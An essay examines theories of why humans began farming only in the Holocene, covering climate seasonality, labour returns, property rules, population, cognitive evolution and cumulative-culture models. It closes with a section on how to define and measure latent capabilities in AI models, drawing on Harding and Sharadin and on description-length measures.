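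Skeletons can be used to check whether people gave up some food for a steadier supply. When a starved child starts growing again, a layer of spongy bone forms inside the long bones that shows up on X-rays as a Harris line. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and 11 Harris lines. The farmers who followed them were about three centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines. Across seven such comparisons, the lines became much rarer in five, stayed about the same in one and increased slightly in one. The Natufians also became shorter when they settled, before cereals were their main food. The model predicts this because it assumes that the loss of food comes with settling rather than with farming.

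### Stronger seasons and earlier farms

To test the idea worldwide, Matranga combined a simulation of the past 22,000 years of climate with dates for the adoption of farming in 160 countries and for its invention in seven regions. The simulation divides the land into squares 3.75 degrees on a side, of which 587 were warm and wet enough to include. The measure of seasonality ignores temperatures below freezing, since plants grow no better at −10°C than at −50°C.

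Places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger adopted farming about 1,000 years earlier, according to Matranga's introduction. The preferred calculation in the results, which adjusts for average climate, latitude and whether a place is in the Americas, gives about 1,500 years. When Matranga compared only squares in the same neighbourhood, the seasonality of rainfall mattered instead of the seasonality of temperature.

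Farming was also more likely to be invented where seasons were stronger. For an otherwise average square in any 500-year period, the estimated odds of inventing it were 1 in 20,000 with no temperature seasonality, 1 in 2,600 with 12°C and 1 in 77 with 33°C. These figures are less precise than they look because they come from only seven inventions. When Matranga left out the places that never adopted farming, seasonality no longer predicted invention with any statistical confidence, though it still predicted when people settled.

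The seven regions also leave out New Guinea, where people had domesticated plants by more than 7,000 years ago. It lies close to the Equator, and its temperature changes little over the year, so it is an awkward case for a theory about winter stores. (Seasonal rainfall might rescue the theory there.)

Matranga then checked the archaeology of seven regions for four things: stronger seasons before farming, settlement before farming, heavy storage only after settlement, and storage before farming. Of the 28 checks, 22 came out as predicted. The most damaging failures are in the Americas. In Mexico, people took up some farming before they settled or stored much food. In eastern North America, they began storing a little while still on the move, then cultivated plants, and only then settled. Matranga suggests that archaeologists may have missed a short settled phase. That is possible, but two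 exceptions in seven regions is a lot if settlement is supposed to come before farming.

Even if the theory is right about the Holocene, it doesn't explain the whole delay. The comparison goes back only 50,000 years. Because orbital cycles repeat, strong seasons had presumably occurred before then, while modern humans were alive, and no farming followed.

### A moderately difficult climate

Another economic theory holds that people lacked knowledge of plants, and that moderately bad weather made them acquire it. Ashraf and Michalopoulos (2010), in *The Climatic Origins of the Neolithic Revolution*, argue that in hard times foragers try plants they used to ignore and make new tools to gather and process them. When the weather improves, they keep the knowledge. Foragers have no need to learn if the climate never changes, and they lose what they have learned if near-glacial cold or drought returns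 and makes farming impossible. Farming should therefore begin earliest where the climate varies by a moderate amount. Richerson and colleagues treat climate swings purely as an obstacle, but in this theory smaller swings helped.

Ashraf and Michalopoulos found, as they expected, that farming came earliest at moderate levels of temperature variation and later at either extreme, both across countries and across excavated sites in Europe and the Middle East. But there are no prehistoric temperature records for the whole world, so for the countries they used monthly temperatures from 1900 to 2000, assuming that the countries with the most variable temperatures in the twentieth century were also the most variable before farming. This is more plausible than it sounds, because mountains and coasts affect temperature variation and stay where they are. Ashraf and Michalopoulos got similar results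 for a smaller set of countries with temperatures from 1500 to 1900, but those temperatures are also from the Holocene, and the theory is largely about what happened as the ice age ended.

Matranga compared the two theories using 750 sites that record the spread of farming from the Middle East into Europe. The theories are hard to separate because places with strong seasons also tend to vary more from year to year (correlation 0.6). Variation between years gave the same hump-shaped pattern when Matranga tested it alone. When the calculation included both factors, the effect of seasonality remained in most versions. The exception was a version that used variation between winters, where rainfall seasonality still mattered but neither temperature seasonality nor variation between winters was statistically significant. Matranga concludes that both factors affected when farming began, and suggests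 that strong seasons may have prepared the way for it while variation between years determined how fast it developed. This comparison also relies on modern climate data. And because farming began only once in the region, the comparison tests what made people adopt farming rather than what made them invent it.

### How much food an hour of work produced

A simpler explanation is that farming produced less food per hour of work than foraging. Bowles compared five foraging populations with 15 cases of cereal farming by hand, allowing for the time spent husking and grinding and for the crop lost in storage or kept for seed. Foragers obtained an average of 1,662 kilocalories per hour of work, about 60 percent more than the farmers' 1,041. After adjusting for the wait until harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops, Bowles puts the foragers' advantage at about 70 percent. Bowles and Bogaard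 report a similar difference for wild grasses alone, which yield about 1,088 kilocalories per hour of work when harvested wild and 677 when cultivated.

On these figures, someone who knew how to grow barley and lived in a climate suited to it might still never plant any, because farming would take several more hours of work a day for the same amount of food.

Nobody can measure the first farmers' returns, so these estimates rely on recent populations. Most of the likely errors make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops, and about 76 percent of a modern einkorn harvest is edible, compared with 46 percent of a harvest from a wild stand. Recent foragers often live on land that farmers didn't want. But the sample of foragers is small and varied, and the data include no farmers of root or fruit crops, which generally need less processing than cereals.

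UC Santa Barbara, by contrast, reports that people who combine farming with foraging "double or triple" what hunter-gatherers get for an hour's work. This conflicts less than it appears to with the finding of a 37 percent loss, because a household that does both can spend each hour on whichever yields more. Foragers take the best foods first, so they may spend the last hour of the day gathering tiny seeds that yield very little. An hour spent planting a small plot on good soil could yield more than that, even if farming is worse on average. Living mainly off crops is much harder to explain, because a household would have to give up its best wild foods as well as its worst. The gap between the two findings is still large, and some of it probably comes from which people and crops the researchers studied.

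Population also matters because crowding lowers the return from foraging, as in Dow and Reed's theory, whereas early farmers with plenty of land could expect roughly the same return from each hour of work. *Spread of the cycles* points out that if the population falls or wild food recovers, farming loses its advantage and people can go back to foraging.

### Plenty or crowding

In *Hindcasting global population densities reveals forces enabling the origin of agriculture*, Kavanagh, Vilela and colleagues (2018) found that farming began in good times. Their population maps go back 21,000 years and cover 12 places where farming began. In all 12, conditions were improving at the time and the land could support more people. They suggest that better conditions gave people the freedom to experiment, and that denser populations shared and refined ideas more easily.

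Conditions improved in much of the world after the ice age, so their improvement in all 12 places where farming began is informative only if they improved more there than in places where nobody started farming. The maps also show how many people the land could have supported, not how many lived there.

Even a real rise in population can support opposite theories of why farming began. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (Weitzel and Codding, 2016) uses radiocarbon dates and numbers of sites to estimate that the region's population rose significantly in the 1,000 years before people domesticated plants there, about 5,000 years ago. Weitzel and Codding take this as support for the idea that people domesticate plants when their population outgrows the available food. But a population also grows when food is plentiful, so the same rise could support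 the theory that people domesticate plants in times of plenty. For the Levant, *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) reports that the ages of people in burials suggest a level or falling population for almost eight centuries before farming. If both reconstructions are right, population growth was not a general condition for farming.

### Owning the harvest

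About half a century ago, two men from the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of the group harvested it and shared it with everyone, as their rule required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up farming.

Bowles and Choi believe that rules like this one kept most foragers from farming. In their model, some people share and others claim to own what they produce. Sharers divide food equally and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners defend their own food and usually leave other people's alone. One owner among sharers is always in a fight, but owners among owners mostly have peace, so ownership pays only when enough people practise it. The necessary share of owners in the group is

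b = [v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)] / 2c

where v is the value of the food, c is the cost of losing a fight, and m is the chance that an owner disputes someone else's claim. Suppose the food is worth 1 and losing a fight costs 2. If owners dispute half of all claims, ownership pays once 87.5 percent of the group practises it. If they dispute a tenth, it pays at 77.5 percent.

Farming makes disputes less likely because it concentrates food in a small space. In early Neolithic Europe, one hectare of wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories that a family of five needed in a year. Foragers ranged over about 60 square kilometres for every five people, which is too much for a family to guard. A farmer also has more to lose, because someone who takes the crop takes months of work. Bowles and Choi show that, once ownership is common, fewer fights can make farming worthwhile even if it produces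 less food per hour of work. In their account, steadier weather helped indirectly by letting more groups stay in one place, where it was obvious who owned which house and which store. People could later apply the same ownership rules to crops.

In the model, a group of sharers reaches 77.5 percent only if enough people happen to break with custom at the same time. If each of ten households had a one-in-five chance of trying ownership, the necessary eight would do so together about once in 13,000 tries. With a hundred households, it would practically never happen. Bowles and Choi admit this problem and suggest that larger villages, like those in Southwest Asia, may have discussed the rules and changed them together. That is plausible, but it means that the chance events driving the model probably didn't drive the change in the region that supplies most of their evidence. Gallagher, Shennan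 and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, re-examined an earlier version of the model and likewise concluded that farming did not have to be more productive.

Australia is the best evidence for a barrier of this kind. Australians had good cropland, borrowed technologies from farming peoples to the north, and gathered wild plants that their neighbours in Melanesia cultivated. So neither poor land nor isolation seems enough to explain why they did not farm. Bowles and Choi also point to 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers recorded, mostly around the middle of the twentieth century. About 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming, and another 23 percent got at least 85 percent. Only 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent, though that range is twice as wide as either of the others. If farming had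 simply become a little more rewarding over time, more societies should have combined it with other sources of food. But by the time these societies were recorded, farmers had been displacing and absorbing their neighbours for thousands of years, which could also explain why so few were in the middle range.

Ownership was evidently not enough. Before Europeans arrived, people in parts of California owned stores, ocean-going boats and bead money but did not farm. The model allows for this, since farming must also be worthwhile once people own things. But it also allows for many other outcomes, including groups that try farming and give it up and groups that develop farming and ownership together, which makes it hard to refute. In Southwest Asia, according to Bowles and Bogaard, storage inside individual houses appeared in the same period as yearly tillage. This suggests that farming and household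 property developed together, and gives less support to the idea that property came first.

### How farming spread is a different question

*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) adapts equations that ecologists use for predators and prey to estimate how farmers and foragers affected each other's numbers in eastern Spain, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. At the start of the modelled period, foragers outnumbered farmers by roughly seven to one in all three regions. The University of Bath said the study overturned traditional thinking by explaining the shift to farming through human interactions rather than climate.

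All three regions received farming from elsewhere, so the study cannot explain why anyone invented it. The study also assumes a constant climate, so it cannot show that climate was unimportant, even to the spread of farming.

From about 5200 BC, farming stopped advancing just south of Denmark for more than a thousand years, and Danish foragers had contact with farmers during that time. Farming spread north after about 4000 BC, and ancient DNA indicates that newcomers brought it. So the local foragers very likely knew about farming for centuries, in a Holocene climate, and mostly did not take it up. Unless the crops did badly that far north, either farming was not worth the effort or something about how the foragers lived hindered it.

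### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of whether people could not farm would be an ice-age community that had every other condition for farming. Suppose archaeologists found a village from a long, cold, unstable period whose people lived there all year and stored grain in their own houses. If they never tilled the soil, climate would be the most likely obstacle. If they kept lasting fields, the climate argument would fail. *The economics of early inequality* dates the rise of settled foraging in Southwest Asia to between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago, late in the ice age and mostly in its final warm spell, so the known villages don't provide this test.

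To find out whether people had no reason to farm, researchers could use stone tools to harvest wild stands and tilled plots of the same plants, including squash and root crops as well as cereals, and compare the returns. They could also study food remains. If falling returns from foraging led people to plant, the remains from before planting should show a growing share of small seeds and other foods that take a lot of work. If people began planting while the best wild foods were still plentiful, they had some other reason. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes people who gathered wild cereals but cut them with sickles only as a small part of a flexible way of getting plant food. They made little use of this quick method, as one would expect if they seldom needed more grain.

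If farming depended on a missing step, signs of that step, such as year-round houses, large stores or household property, should appear before tilled soil in every region where farming began, not just in Southwest Asia. Excavators could apply Weide's weed test elsewhere and date the stores and fields separately. The order may be hard to see if *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* is right that people moved from gathering to farming in small steps, each giving them slightly more control over their plants. Mexico and eastern North America are the best places to look, because people there seem to have planted before they settled. If further excavation confirms that order, settling down may have helped the first farmers of Southwest Asia, but not every people had to do so before they could farm.

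## Was the ability to farm already there?

The explanations so far attribute the late origin of farming to the climate, poor returns or a missing step such as storage. They depend on people having been able to farm once the obstacle was gone. If people's minds were not yet capable of farming, there was no latent ability for the environment to suppress.

Learning to farm is also much easier than inventing farming. Almost anyone can learn to grow barley from a parent or neighbour. Inventing barley farming took many people over many generations, and none of them knew where it was leading. People 100,000 years ago may have been able to learn farming from a teacher, even if their society had no realistic chance of inventing it.

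### What the independent origins prove

The main argument that the ability was old is that farming began separately on several continents within a few thousand years. If farming had first required a new kind of brain, much the same genetic change would have had to happen in all of these populations at nearly the same time. It seems more likely that one outside change affected people who were already able to farm.

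A rough calculation shows how unlikely a coincidence would be. Suppose eight populations each started farming at a random moment in the last 50,000 years. The earliest and latest starts in Price and Bar-Yosef's eight regions are 6,500 years apart, which is a fraction w = 0.13 of that time. The chance that all eight random starts would fall so close together is

8w⁷ − 7w⁸

or about 1 in 225,000. The exact figure means little, since people had not even reached the Americas for much of the period, but chance alone is clearly a poor explanation.

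Shared ancestry could also explain the timing, without chance or an outside cause. All these peoples descend from the same ancestors, so a slow mental change that began in those ancestors and continued at the same pace in every branch would have brought the branches to any given level together, much as cousins in different countries reach puberty at about the same age. But the pace would have had to stay remarkably even in populations of very different sizes, living in deserts, rainforests and tundra. Useful genes can also spread between neighbours, though they could hardly have reached the Americas once the sea had flooded the land between Siberia and Alaska.

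The spread of farming also made its independent starts closer together in time than they would otherwise have been. Farmers expanded into the lands of people who might have invented farming themselves 5,000 years later, which prevented any such late inventions. This can't explain the whole pattern, because no Old World farmers reached the Americas before people there had invented farming themselves.

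The common ancestors of these peoples therefore probably already had whatever mental ability farming requires. Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, reasons the same way about language. People on every continent can speak, so their ancestors could presumably speak before they spread out of Africa some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution's 'great leap forward'* (2020) traces shared abilities much further back, to common ancestors 260,000 to 350,000 years ago, because people in every culture sing, dance, make art and decorate their bodies. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (Peoples, Duda and Marlowe, 2016) also mentions the possibility that the capacity for complex culture is older than the first split among modern human lineages, which separated the ancestors of southern Africa's San people from everyone else. But shared behaviors like singing don't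 show that those common ancestors were able to farm, and later interbreeding could have spread an ability that arose after the split. The independent origins of farming also provide little evidence about whether the ability to farm is older than the split, because the San did not invent farming.

So the separate origins of farming are good evidence that people had the ability to farm about 60,000 years ago, but weak evidence about whether they had it in the warm period 125,000 years ago, when the question matters most.

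### Did minds become modern late?

The archaeologist Richard Klein puts the decisive mental change at around 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools become common. According to *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, Klein attributes the start of human culture to a single genetic change that made people far more adaptable. A change that late would explain why nobody farmed in the previous warm period.

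The genetic evidence is a problem for the theory. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through populations that had separated long before, including those in southern Africa. It could have spread through interbreeding, but an important mutation that spread so quickly should have left a clear mark in everyone's DNA, and geneticists have not found a convincing one. The best-known candidate was FOXP2, a gene involved in speech. Researchers then found the supposedly modern version in Neanderthals, and a 2018 study of a more diverse group of people found no sign of recent selection on it.

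Archaeologists have also challenged the idea of a sudden change. In *The revolution that wasn't*, a 2000 review of the African evidence, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks found that Africans had made blades and bone tools, processed pigment, fished and traded over long distances tens of thousands of years before these practices appeared in Europe. The practices turned up one by one in Africa, at sites far apart in space and time. On this reading, the European record looks abrupt because people arrived there with habits that had developed slowly elsewhere.

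American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes how researchers came to treat this European break as a worldwide event after a late-1980s conference in Cambridge. *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* places a gradual change in behaviour between roughly 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people were piercing shells for necklaces and engraving patterns on ochre by about 70,000 years ago.

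This is strong evidence against a single late mutation, but weaker evidence that minds were fully modern from the start, because behaviour could have changed gradually as brains did.

Skulls provide some evidence that brains changed gradually. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes the braincases from Jebel Irhoud as still long rather than rounded. Today's rounder shape develops mostly in the first year after birth. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* explains that regions at the top and back of the brain expand during that year in humans but not in chimpanzees. In 2018, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared fossil braincases of different ages and concluded that braincases reached the present range of shapes only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

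But a rounder skull doesn't necessarily mean a different brain. In 2022, a team led by Christoph Zollikofer examined children's skulls from Herto in Ethiopia and from two sites in Israel, all roughly 100,000 years old or more. The brain almost stops growing when the first permanent molars come in, but the face keeps growing for years. Until those molars came in, the fossil children's braincases were shaped like those of modern children, and the difference appeared only as their faces grew. The team concluded that brains had not changed much in 200,000 years and that the adult skulls differed because of chewing or breathing. Skulls of children that old are very rare, so the conclusion rests on a few individuals. But even if the 2018 study is right about brains, the change was complete more than 20,000 years before anyone farmed.

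### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA shows that human genes kept changing after farming began. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether when a person lived helped predict which version they carried, after accounting for relatedness. A steady trend that ancestry cannot explain is a sign of natural selection, and they found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome.

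They then looked at polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a given trait in people today. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago.

The schooling result does not seem to be an artefact of migration. It also appeared when Akbari and colleagues took their weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europe. It appeared more weakly with weights from family studies, which can separate a gene's direct effect on a child from the effect of the parents' genes on the child's upbringing.

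The connection to the ability to invent farming is much less clear. Nobody took intelligence tests or went to school for most of that time, and the variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The researchers found no trend in variants linked to brain volume. Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples* that studies of living people can only weigh variants that still differ between people, so they may miss ones that mattered in the past.

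Most of this selection also came too late to have caused farming in Southwest Asia, where people were already harvesting wild cereals intensively, and selection in West Eurasia cannot explain farming in Mexico or New Guinea. The trend cannot have continued at this speed for long. At 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years, people 125,000 years ago would have scored about nine standard deviations below today's average, which is absurd. Akbari and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that it lasted long. Selection this widespread, continued for tens of thousands of years, should have left many variants carried by everyone in one population and nobody in another, but geneticists find only a handful. One explanation Akbari and colleagues offer is that selection became stronger because people's way of life was changing so fast, which would make it more a result of farming than a cause.

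Studies that reach further back seem to disagree. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that scores related to cognition stagnated or fell slightly in Europe between the early Upper Palaeolithic, which began more than 40,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a clear rise in a general cognition score among 3,244 people who lived between 18,775 and 150 years ago, while a score related to language stayed flat. But that period includes the whole history of farming in the region, so the rise could have happened entirely after farming began. To show that cognition changed first, researchers would need to find a rise in cognition scores before farming began, in several of the places where it started.

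### Renfrew's paradox

If people's minds were ready 60,000 years ago or more, why did they take so long to do much with them? Renfrew, a Cambridge archaeologist, named this problem the "sapient paradox". CARTA's *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* includes the same question, "So what took so long?"

Renfrew divides human history into two phases. In the first, genes and culture evolved together until our species took its present form. In the second, after people left Africa, culture caused nearly all the change. He argues that a baby born 60,000 years ago would have had almost the same innate abilities as one born today, so genes cannot explain cities or writing. Given the 2026 results, "almost the same" seems too strong a description of the genome. The conclusion about farming still holds, because no one has shown a corresponding genetic change in the peoples who invented it.

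In *The sapient paradox*, a review in the journal *Brain*, Donald (2009) considers two ways to dissolve the problem. Perhaps the ice age prevented farming, and people took it up soon after it became possible. Or perhaps there was no real delay, because people spent the supposedly idle years inventing boats, painting, sculpture and navigation, gradually accumulating mental tools until they reached a tipping point. Donald finds both replies reasonable but still thinks the acceleration in the last 10,000 years needs an explanation.

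Renfrew's answer is that people acquire many ideas by handling things. The Indus civilisation used stone cubes as standard weights, which presupposes an idea of weight, and people probably got that idea from holding one object in each hand. In the same way, keeping animals and sowing fields would have forced people to think about who owned them. This is a good account of what farming led to, but it is less help with why farming began, because the concepts Renfrew discusses most (property, measurement and money) mostly came with settled life or long after it. If people needed farming to acquire an idea, the lack of that idea can hardly have been what delayed farming.

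The lecture's more useful suggestion is that minds are partly collective. Much of what people know how to do depends on conventions and skills that no individual invented, and Renfrew notes that later generations sometimes lost them. Cave painting in France and Spain, for example, lasted for thousands of years and then disappeared.

### Skills that need a crowd

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how a population can lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who surpasses the teacher. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

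Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for difficult skills. β measures how much the copies vary. The average improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

A group needs about 83 learners to maintain a simple skill, where α is five times β. It needs about 620 if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. Suppose 1,000 people practise a skill where α is seven times β, and slowly improve at it. If disease leaves only 500 of them, the group's average ability falls each generation until the skill is simple enough for 500 people to maintain.

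Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the ice age. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and used an unusually small set of tools. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but had given up both thousands of years before. Henrich thought the island had too few people to keep up the harder skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed. He argued that foragers' toolkits depend more on how risky their environment is than on population size, and that the Tasmanians' simple tools were adequate for the way they lived.

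Data from other islands give the model mixed support. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the sea-fishing tools of ten Pacific societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between those extremes, the number of kinds follows population only loosely. The 8,000 people of the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds, fewer than half as many as the 4,800 people of Yap.

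Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 by simulating many small groups that exchanged migrants. In the simulations, denser populations with more migration kept more complex skills. The researchers then estimated past populations from genetic data and calculated that sub-Saharan Africa reached about 100,000 years ago the density that Europe had when modern behaviour appeared there, some 45,000 years ago. This would explain why ornaments and fine tools appear early in parts of Africa, and why they could disappear again if the population shrank.

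Klein and Teresa Steele used shellfish to test the population half of this argument. Heavy gathering leaves few old, large shellfish, so small shells in a rubbish heap suggest a large population. In 2013 they reported that South African shells from the time of the early ornaments were consistently larger than those from after about 50,000 years ago. They concluded that the early ornaments had not come from a growing population, although shellfish on one coast may not reflect population across a continent.

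Krist Vaesen and three colleagues went further in 2016, arguing that the models link population to culture only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The equation depends heavily on learners finding and copying the most skilled person in the whole population. Children who learn only from their parents gain nothing from a larger population. The claim that a larger population produces farming is therefore not well supported. It is much harder to dispute the weaker claim that farming needs skills that no one person could invent and that a group can lose.

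Population size also depends on the environment. Richerson and colleagues showed that populations fairly quickly grow to the limit of what the land can support. If ice-age groups were too small or too scattered to build up difficult skills, it was probably because the climate could not support more people with the tools they had.

### Does missing knowledge count as a latent ability?

A pianist without a piano has a latent ability to play, because the pianist could play as soon as one arrived. A musical child who has never had a lesson has no such ability yet, although the child might play just as well after ten years of practice with a teacher. Calling both abilities latent would hide this difference in how soon each person could play.

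The foragers discussed here differ in the same way. The two Batek men who planted rice could clearly farm. Danish foragers who had lived near farmers for centuries could probably have started farming within a few seasons. The Natufians had sickles, food stores and a close knowledge of wild cereals, but they had no one to copy, and their successors needed many generations to develop farming. As far as anyone knows, people 125,000 years ago had almost none of the practices that farming builds on.

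It therefore makes sense to call farming a latent ability of the Danes and the Batek, and perhaps of the later Natufians. People in the last warm period had at most an ability to learn and the potential to develop farming if conditions stayed good for long enough. A looser definition would include them, but it would also imply that ice-age hunters had a latent ability to build airliners, since their descendants eventually did.

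The rate condition therefore matters for abilities that people still have to develop, and hardly at all for ones they already have.

### The least intelligent species that could do it

The late start of farming also features in an argument about how human intelligence compares with what is possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). The argument is that evolution raises intelligence slowly, but a civilisation grows quickly once it is possible, so a species should start one soon after it becomes clever enough, before evolution can make it much cleverer. Bostrom's earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence* (2009), suggests that brain power may be the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

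In a 2025 online discussion of genetic enhancement, one participant used this idea to argue that human intelligence was still rising and had not settled at a level that evolution favoured. As evidence, the participant claimed from memory that brain size had increased steadily throughout human evolution. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) confirms that brains grew fourfold over seven million years but describes the growth as very irregular rather than steady, and modern human brains have, if anything, shrunk a little.

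Another participant cited ancient DNA from the laboratory that later produced the 2026 study, and took it to mean that average IQ in Europe had risen from about 70 to 100 in 9,000 years. That would be a rise of two standard deviations, but the published rise in the genetic score is 0.74. This would equal 11 IQ points even if the score captured every genetic influence on the tests, and it captures only some of them.

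The main objection is that the separate origins of farming suggest a change in climate set it off, and that people had been clever enough to farm long before. If so, the date of the first farms does not show when humans became capable of farming. This is right, but it leaves open whether "long before" means 30,000 years or 300,000.

Bostrom's defender accepted that climate was the trigger but replied that it hardly matters. The last ice age began about 115,000 years ago, while human evolution from apes took millions of years, so the ice could have delayed civilisation for only a small part of that time. The arithmetic is correct, since about 103,000 years of ice is 1.5 percent of the seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even if people had been able to farm for 300,000 years before they started, the delay would be little more than 4 percent of those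 seven million years.

A modest version of Bostrom's idea still holds, in which humans are fairly close to the threshold by evolutionary standards, although years are a poor measure of distance because brains evolved in bursts. But the late start of farming doesn't show that humans are barely above that threshold. The original reasoning, that a cleverer species would have started sooner, works only if intelligence was what held people back. Even a much cleverer species would have struggled to live off a few crops in a climate that kept changing.

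The defender then asked why, if people had been clever enough for a long time, they did not start farming before the last ice age. Earlier ice ages took up most of the time before 115,000 years ago too, so people had less opportunity to start than the question implies. Still, there was a warm period, and its climate may have been steady for 10,000 years.

The reply suggested that either people then were almost capable of farming and another 100,000 years of gradual evolution was enough, or natural selection became stronger or changed direction during the ice age, perhaps when the population was very small. Both explanations are genetic and would have to fit the evidence that the ability was in place before people spread around the world. People may instead have entered that warm period with minds much like ours but far less to build on than the Natufians had. The Natufians and their successors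 took about 4,000 years to get from the first villages to tilled fields, so people who first had to learn to live in villages, store grain and harvest it efficiently could easily have run out of time.

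## What it means for an AI model to have a latent capability

Nobody can test how much help people 125,000 years ago would have needed to become farmers, but researchers can run that kind of experiment on AI models. They can copy a model that fails at a task, give each copy a different kind of help and see which copies succeed. A success is hard to interpret, because some kinds of help bring out an ability the model already had, while others do the task for it.

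### Competence and performance

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of Kevin, who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery but gets it wrong in a badly lit room. The bad light worsens Kevin's performance, which is what he does on a particular occasion, but doesn't change his competence, which is the skill itself. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing.

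Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to language models by treating the model as nothing more than its trained numbers and the calculation that uses them. The wording of the request, the tools and even the random choice between likely words count as background conditions. A better prompt can raise a model's score without changing any of the trained numbers, so it improves the performance and leaves the competence alone. (They make an exception for very elaborate scaffolds, which they would count as creating a new model.)

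This suggests a simple definition, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on models assume something like this. But the definition is far too broad. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. Someone could write such a prompt for every sum, so any model that can repeat a number would count as able to add.

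Their solution is to count only the cases in which the model is "trying" to do the task, in a thin sense that requires no wishes or intentions. A model is trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing does. If the user changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is repeating an answer will still say 57.

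Similar checks have exposed shortcuts in real models. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it answered yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. In 2019, a team led by Tom McCoy wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT was less accurate on them.

The improved definition still gives only a yes or a no, which can be awkward. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to call it able to do something that no prompt can bring about. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and sketch a possible amendment, but a suggestion in one of their footnotes is more useful. They write that if a little further training is enough to make a model do something,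 the original model probably had the ability already, and the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

### Cost as the measure

If we extend that suggestion, latency is a matter of degree. When a model does not show a capability in its present setting, the capability is more latent if it takes less information, training or outside help to bring it out.

Counting the information needed to get the right answer from a model rules out absurd cases of latent capability. Harding and Sharadin describe a model called UNIFORM, which ignores the question and picks every piece of text at random. For any question, some sequence of picks would produce the right answer, so UNIFORM answers correctly under some conditions. But if UNIFORM picks from 100,000 pieces of text and the answer is ten pieces long, specifying the right sequence takes 10 × log₂(100,000), or about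 166 bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Writing out the answer takes the same 166 bits, so UNIFORM contributes nothing. By contrast, an instruction to work step by step is a few words long and can help with thousands of problems whose answers it doesn't contain.

Training examples are harder to price, because much of what they contain may be useless or already familiar to the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count only the information that a model absorbs from its examples and that also helps with new questions. Just before training on each example, the model gives the correct answer some probability p. That answer then costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for an even guess between yes and no and about 0.1 bits if p is 93 percent. The amount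 absorbed is

absorbed = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the costs of the n training answers, and L is the average cost of an answer to a new question once training is over.

Suppose two models begin by guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions. One already has the relevant ability, and its loss drops to 0.1 bits per answer after five examples. The other has to learn the ability and needs sixty examples to reach the same loss. A third model trains on answers chosen by coin toss.

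| Model | Bits absorbed from 10 examples | Bits absorbed from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Has to learn it | 0 | 54 |
| Trains on random answers | 0 | 0 |

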